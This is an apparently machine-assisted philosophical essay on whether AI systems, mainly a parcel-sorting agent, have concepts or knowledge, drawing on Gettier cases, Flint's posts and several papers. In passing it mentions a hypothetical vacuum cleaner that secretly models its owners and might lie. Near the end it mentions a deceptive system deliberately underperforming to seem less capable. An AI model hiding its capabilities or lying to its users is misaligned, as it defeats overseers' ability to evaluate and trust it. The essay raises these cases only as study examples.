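Averaging the rows could give Putnam and the agent similar scores if sorting carried enough weight, although they have almost nothing in common. In people, most of these abilities usually develop together, so we seldom have to choose between them when we talk about "having a concept", but a machine can have some without the others. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that these patterns may reveal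 parts of what we mean by "concept" that earlier research mostly missed.

A chatbot that explains glass, combines ideas about it in new ways and accepts sensible corrections has a reasonable claim to the concept on most of these accounts, though contact and accountability are still disputed. The depot's agent has only one of the five abilities, and that one depends heavily on the scanner. It is fair to say that the agent detects glass, but saying that it has the concept *glass* implies many abilities it lacks.

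## Whether the agent knows in the ordinary sense

If the depot's agent lacks the concept *glass*, it can't know that a parcel contains glass, because nobody can know something they are unable to think. But an agent that had the concept might still fail to know for other reasons. So we will grant the agent the concept, treat each choice of the padded belt as a belief that the parcel contains glass, and ask whether the agent then knows which parcels contain glass.

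The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* explains that someone knows whether a shop is open by knowing a proposition, either that it is open or that it isn't. Similarly, knowing which parcels contain glass means knowing, of each parcel, that it does or that it doesn't. A criterion such as PAC learning only limits how often a rule errs over a whole stream of parcels, so an agent can meet it and still not know whether the parcel in front of it contains glass.

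People also talk of knowing *how* to do something, such as ride a bicycle. Philosophers dispute how this relates to knowing *that* something is true. If the staff mean only that the agent knows how to sort glass, its sorting record is most of the evidence they need.

### Information without knowledge

An agent that knows about glass must at least carry information about it. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Flint (2021) tried to work out what else knowledge requires. Flint worried, for example, about a robot vacuum cleaner that has built a model of human psychology without its owner's knowledge. Questioning the machine wouldn't help if it might lie, so Flint wanted a definition that we could apply to a physical system without first deciding which parts of it are agents or computers. Flint tried four definitions and rejected them all.

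A map in a computer's memory looks nothing like the coastline it represents. This is a counterexample to the simplest account of knowledge, on which a region accumulates knowledge by coming to look more like its surroundings, as a sheet of paper does while someone draws a map on it.

The next candidate was mutual information, which measures how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another. This handles the computer, but it would also credit a rock in orbit with knowledge. Light bouncing off the Earth leaves subatomic traces on the rock that hold an enormous amount of information about human affairs, yet few people would say that the rock knows anything about us. So if researchers show that a model's weights contain no information about a fact, the model doesn't know it, but finding some information isn't enough to show that it does.

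The commenter duck_master was willing to accept that the rock has knowledge, at least if we describe it in subatomic detail. Flint replied that a vacuum cleaner with video recordings of people is less worrying than one with a model of their psychology, even if the recordings contain everything needed to build the model. The difference is whether the information is ready to act on. When duck_master suggested that this depends on how simply the information is represented, Flint gave the example of someone who carves the moon's position into a piece of wood every night. The carving is very simple, but it isn't useful in the way a textbook on Newtonian mechanics is, even if the textbook's format is more complicated.

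Flint's third definition counts information as knowledge only if it is in a *digital abstraction layer*. This is a way of grouping a system's detailed physical states into coarser ones, such as the 0s and 1s of computer memory, so that one can predict the next coarse state without knowing the details. The rock's subatomic traces no longer count, but a video camera's recordings do. Under this definition, a computer that only records everything it observes would acquire more knowledge than a person who forgets the details but can build a model and act on it.

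Deriving a model from a recording can't add information about the outside world, because it involves no new observations. A complete log of the depot's scanner readings and the staff's corrections therefore contains at least as much information as any rule derived from it. But a new member of staff who had only the log would have to work out the rule before sorting anything.

The last definition is based on action instead. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* describes a computer that is searching for a satellite and has enough power to transmit to it only once. As the computer closes in on one position, it becomes more likely to fail if the satellite is somewhere else. This suggests testing an agent by moving it to a different environment partway through a task and checking whether it does worse there than if it had started there.

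A go-kart that builds up a picture of a right turn as it approaches will take the turn badly if somebody swaps in a left turn at the last moment, because it has already begun to steer right. A go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall will do the same thing whether or not the turn is swapped, even if it carries a hard drive that records data from all its sensors. The test credits only the first go-kart with knowledge, which seems right.

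In the counterexample, a ship's crew draw an accurate map of a coastline, then go down with the ship and the map. Nobody acts on the map, so by this definition the crew's work produced no knowledge. One commenter didn't find this troubling, since the ship was acquiring information that was then lost. Flint objected that he would want to know about the vacuum cleaner's model of human psychology even if the vacuum cleaner never acted on it.

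Another reply to *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* points out that, by the same reasoning, the recording go-kart has knowledge, because somebody could retrieve its hard drive just as somebody could have boarded the ship. The two cases differ in how much work it takes to get from the data to a decision. Another comment proposes making the definition relative to a user. Under this definition, a map contains accessible knowledge of a coastline for a particular navigator to the extent that the navigator can steer by the coastline while looking only at the map.

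Flint hoped for something less relative, which would distinguish an ordinary rock from an alien artefact designed to teach physics to whoever finds it. But the relative version seems good enough for judging an agent, because the judge has already specified which agent is supposed to have the concept. The judge is asking what this network, with these files, can do with the information it has.

The test still doesn't distinguish an agent that follows stickers from one that checks for glass. If somebody replaces a stickered box of tumblers with an unmarked box of books just after the scan, both agents will send the books to the padded belt, though neither would have done so if it had scanned the books. Both acted on information about the first box, but the test doesn't show whether that information was about the box's contents or its sticker.

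### Right answers and luck

Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, almost all philosophers who study knowledge agree that Edmund Gettier refuted this definition in 1963. His cases involve beliefs that are true and justified but don't seem to be knowledge.

*Learning Ex Nihilo* (Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, 2019) retells one of Gettier's cases. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, because Jones has always had one and has just offered him a lift in one. Smith infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. In fact the Ford is a rental, and Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith had good reason for his belief, but it is true only by luck.

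Philosophers have tried many times to repair the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* lists several attempts, including Alvin Goldman's requirement that the belief be appropriately caused, Robert Nozick's that it be *sensitive* and Ernest Sosa's that it be *safe*. Roughly, a belief is sensitive if the person wouldn't have held it had it been false, and safe if the person couldn't easily have been wrong.

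These conditions give different verdicts on two parcels that the sticker-following agent sorts correctly:

1. A glass factory's packing machine puts a sticker on every carton of glass and on nothing else. The agent sends one of its cartons to the padded belt.
2. A family reuses an old carton that already has a sticker, and happens to be sending tumblers. The agent sends this to the padded belt too.

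The factory's carton has a sticker because it contains glass. Without glass, it would have had no sticker, and the agent would have used the ordinary belt. The agent's belief is therefore appropriately caused and sensitive, and seems safe as well. The family's sticker, however, has nothing to do with the tumblers. If the family had been sending boots, the agent would still have chosen the padded belt and been wrong.

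A test that compares the agent's choices with the parcels' contents counts both cases as correct. So the agent is right about 999 ordinary parcels in 1,000, but that figure doesn't measure how many it knows about. It may know about nearly all of them, if most senders apply stickers because of what they are sending.

We often say that people know things from signs, even when the signs depend on arrangements that somebody else could change. A driver knows from the gauge that the tank is nearly empty, and a member of staff who recognises the factory's sticker would probably say "I know there's glass in that one" without opening it. So the fact that the agent is right only while senders use stickers doesn't by itself show that it knows nothing about glass. Whether it knows depends on how easily that practice could change. The agent's success is less of an accident if insurers require the stickers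 than if they are a passing habit among a few senders.

If the factory's carton arrived instead at the second depot, where 1 parcel in 10 has a sticker but no glass, the agent would give the same right answer for the same reason. But it could now easily have been wrong about a parcel with a sticker, so by the safety condition it would no longer know, although nothing about the agent or the carton would have changed. People's intuitions about cases like this are less firm than their intuitions about Smith's case, partly because it isn't clear whether the relevant alternatives include every sender at the depot or only this factory.

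A minimal pair is a stricter test than this kind of knowledge requires. It removes the glass but leaves the sticker, so the sticker-following agent fails every pair. Sensitivity depends on what would actually have happened if the parcel had held no glass, and in the factory's case the parcel would have had no sticker either. An agent can therefore know that a parcel contains glass without having learned to sort by glass, just as the driver can know about the petrol without being able to see into the tank.

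In other cases the formal criterion is too lenient. Suppose that at a third depot only 1 parcel in 1,000 contains glass, and an agent sends every parcel to the ordinary belt. It too is right 999 times in 1,000, but it seems wrong to say it knows that any particular parcel is free of glass. It is like someone with one ticket in a raffle of 1,000, who has almost certainly lost but doesn't know it until she hears the result. If the raffle had a million tickets, she would be even more likely to have lost, but she still wouldn't know it. So lowering ε from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million wouldn't make the criterion match what we ordinarily mean by knowing.

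### Having reasons

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu apply the traditional definition of knowledge strictly. They hold that an agent has learned something only if it ends up with knowledge, which requires a true belief and a "cogent, expressible, surveyable justification" for it. They conclude that most of what AI researchers call learning, including deep learning, isn't learning.

Their model of a learner is someone like Herman, a camper who knows almost nothing about astronomy. He sees a light moving steadily across the night sky. He reasons that it can't be an alien spacecraft, because a second one soon follows, and the newspapers would be full of such sightings if they were routine. It is also moving too fast to be a high-altitude jet. He then notices that it blocks out the stars behind it, and concludes that it is a satellite. He reaches this conclusion without having been given labelled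 examples of satellites, and he can state each step of his argument.

By this standard, an agent that checks for glass and sorts all 16 kinds of parcel correctly does no better than one that follows stickers, because neither can give a reason, and greater accuracy wouldn't change that.

Requiring an agent to explain or justify what it knows seems too strict for the ordinary sense of "know". A dog can know where its bowl is, and most people know a friend's voice on the phone without being able to explain what they recognise. The requirement makes more sense in mathematics, where a correct guess is worth much less than a proof, or for a doctor who has to defend a diagnosis.

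Many current chatbots can produce an argument on request, but they meet the condition only if that argument is what supports the answer. When Qwen3-32B added five-digit numbers by a stated rule, most of its right answers came with faulty working, which couldn't justify them even if something else inside the model did.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also propose a solution to Gettier's problem. They grade knowledge from level 1, where the belief is more likely than not, to level 5, where it is certain, and hold that Smith does know, at level 1. An advantage of this grading is that it credits an uncertain learner with some knowledge. The problem is that Smith's evidence, though strong by ordinary standards, had nothing to do with why his belief was true. The family's carton raises the same difficulty. A sticker is excellent evidence of glass at the first depot, so a scale that measures the strength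 of the evidence would put the factory's carton and the family's at the same level.

### Knowledge as ability

A more generous approach defines a kind of knowledge that machines can have. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, say that a language model has *instrumental knowledge* when it can give relevant and approximately true answers to a wide enough range of prompts. They contrast this with *worldly knowledge*, which people get by using a mental model of how the world works. They take worldly knowledge to be the kind that philosophers have tried to analyse in terms of truth, belief and justification.

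Yildirim and Paul illustrate the difference with OpenAI's GPT-4. Asked whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, GPT-4 correctly chose the ball on the box in all ten attempts. Asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it wrongly chose the cube on the sphere in eight of ten attempts. Someone who imagined the objects would hardly have noticed the change of words. They suggest that the model might have been comparing how plausible the two phrases were, a method that works better for common phrases than for rare ones.

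GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its mistake is poor evidence about current models. The mistake still shows why a judge should ask the same question in different words and check that the answer stays the same. Minimal pairs only test whether the answer changes when it should.

Yildirim and Paul think instrumental knowledge involves more than familiarity with patterns of words, since a model also has to infer what task a text sets in order to predict it well. For example, the abbreviation "TL;DR" usually means that a summary follows. Instrumental knowledge may be enough for machine translation, even without worldly knowledge, because a system could learn how phrases in two languages correspond without connecting either language to the physical world.

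Yildirim and Paul also think that predicting text could lead to some worldly knowledge. A model's weights are too small to store all its training text, so training has to compress it, and one way to compress descriptions of the world is to recover the processes that produced them. Their best example is the representation of the board inside Othello-GPT. But Othello has a small board with easily listed states, and the network was trained on a great many games. The evidence from ordinary language was weaker. In one study, the similarities between colours in language models correlated at only about 0.2 with the distances between those colours in human perception. Since colours are relatively simple and people often write about them, Yildirim and Paul doubt that models trained on text do much better with space or physics, though they expect larger models to improve.

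So on their view, worldly knowledge comes in degrees, and a coarse version is enough for most tasks. A person can catch a ball without simulating its flight exactly. The depot's agent would have very little of either kind, since it answers only one question and has no model of what happens to glass when a belt jolts it.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reports a reply in which Goddu and colleagues say that language models "don't know anything" in the human sense. Goddu's group calls it "misguided and downright dangerous" to credit the models with even part of human-like knowledge, because this misleads people about what the technology can't do.

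Saying that a model "knows" something can mislead people about what it can do. Someone who heard that GPT-4 knew about balls and boxes would have wrongly expected it to cope with spheres and cubes. But this is more a reason to specify which questions a model can answer, and in what forms, than to say that it knows nothing. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that models can develop internal representations that track the outside world, but point out that this doesn't settle whether they have knowledge in the human sense. If the disagreement is about what "know" implies, better test scores alone are unlikely to end it.

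### Knowing that one knows

A learner that identifies a concept in the limit may have the right rule without ever being able to tell that it is right. Some philosophers would deny that such a learner knows, because they hold that anyone who knows something must know that they know it.

Requiring an agent to know that it knows seems too demanding. A toddler can know where the biscuits are without any idea of what knowledge is. The requirement also leads to an endless regress, since someone who has to know that they know would then have to know *that* too. And people would often fail to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* describes luck as a special threat to this kind of reflective knowledge. If it is partly luck that I am not in a situation like Smith's, it is hard to see how I could know that I'm not.

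An agent can be *calibrated*, meaning that it is right as often as its stated confidence implies, and still lack this self-knowledge. Suppose the sticker-following agent reports 99.9% confidence in every answer. On the first depot's traffic that is perfectly calibrated, and if the staff have told it to abstain whenever its confidence falls below 99%, it will never abstain. But it is as confident about the family's carton as about the factory's, so nobody can use its confidence to tell which answers are lucky. At the second depot it would still report 99.9% while getting at least 1 parcel in 10 wrong.

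Abstaining whenever the remaining hypotheses disagree works better. An agent still undecided between the glass rule and the sticker rule would sort the family's tumblers correctly, but would have abstained if the same carton had held boots. Its answer about the tumblers is therefore safe, meaning that it couldn't easily have been wrong, provided that the scanner works and the right rule is among those the agent considers. But the agent only needs to compare two rules to do this, so it doesn't need a belief about its own knowledge.

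Carrying information about oneself is also not enough for knowledge. In a comment on *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, a reader pointed out that a computer's physical state determines its 0s and 1s, so the mutual information between the two equals the entropy of the 0s and 1s, a measure of how uncertain they are. A computer has that much information about itself whether or not it has built a model of its own workings. Flint had thought that abstraction layers solved the problem of self-knowledge, but agreed that they don't.

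An agent may also say "I don't know" when it does know. Flint rejected measuring an AI system's knowledge by its bets because a deceptive system might accept losses now to seem less capable than it is. Abstention is therefore better evidence about an agent that has no reason to hide what it knows, such as one that only sorts parcels.

### What depends on the answer

Whether we say someone knows something can also depend on what they are about to do. An employee may say she knows an unmarked box contains no glass, then withdraw the claim when she hears the box might contain a customer's antique vase.

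Some philosophers conclude that knowledge itself depends on the knower's interests. Weatherson (2024) reports in *Knowledge* that most of them think people lose knowledge when the stakes are high. Weatherson himself thinks they lose it when the odds are long, meaning that they would risk a lot to gain a little, which often happens when checking before acting is trivially easy.

Weatherson gives a condition that he considers true but not a full explanation. A change of interests makes someone lose the knowledge that *p* if and only if they become interested in a question that has one rational answer on their evidence and a different one if they take *p* for granted. At the depot, let *p* be "this unmarked box contains no glass", and suppose that 1 unmarked box in 2,000 does contain glass. The padded belt costs an extra 5p per parcel:

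- *Cheap tumblers.* If any glass would be worth £20, the expected loss on the ordinary belt is 1p. The ordinary belt is the better choice whether or not she takes *p* for granted, so she can still know that *p*.
- *An antique vase.* If the glass would be worth £2,000, the expected loss is £1. On her evidence she should use the padded belt, but if she took *p* for granted she would use the ordinary one. She no longer knows that *p*.
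- *An easy check.* The glass would be worth only £20 again, but she can now look inside for half a penny. Checking is worth it, since it avoids an expected loss of 1p, but it would be pointless if she took *p* for granted. She again loses the knowledge, although little is at stake.

In the last case she would be risking £20 to save half a penny, odds of 4,000 to 1. This is why Weatherson's view and the high-stakes view differ here.

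No fixed tolerance would be right across these changes. If the only alternative is the padded belt, the ordinary belt is worth using as long as the chance of glass is below the cost of padding divided by the value of the glass. This threshold is 1 in 400 for the tumblers and 1 in 40,000 for the vase. The staff could set a different tolerance for each type of goods, which is sensible whatever one thinks about knowledge.

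It is less clear whose interests should count. The staff member cares about the vase, but the depot's agent doesn't and only has to decide which belt to use. If only the knower's interests matter, the agent could still know after a change that means the staff no longer do. If the speaker's interests matter, two people could disagree about whether the agent knows without either being mistaken. A simpler explanation is that the staff member knew all along and said "I don't know" only to mean that somebody should check. A judge can avoid the dispute by stating the error rate and letting each user decide whether it is low enough.

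### Gaps that a stricter criterion could close

Better tests can guard against luck. The staff could repack the family's carton with boots and see whether the agent notices, or ask a sample of senders why their parcels have stickers. They could also require the agent to abstain when its remaining rules disagree. If they required it to make no errors on any kind of parcel that could turn up, however the scanner failed, the agent could never be right merely by luck. But hardly any real agent would pass, and neither would most people, so this standard would be too strict to match the ordinary meaning of "know".

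Greater accuracy wouldn't make the agent able to give its reasons or use a model of the world. A judge can test for those abilities separately, but no test can settle whether knowledge requires them. People who say that dogs and toddlers know things evidently don't always think knowledge requires giving reasons. A depot that only wants fewer breakages probably doesn't need the agent's reasons, but one that has to defend its decisions to an insurer does.
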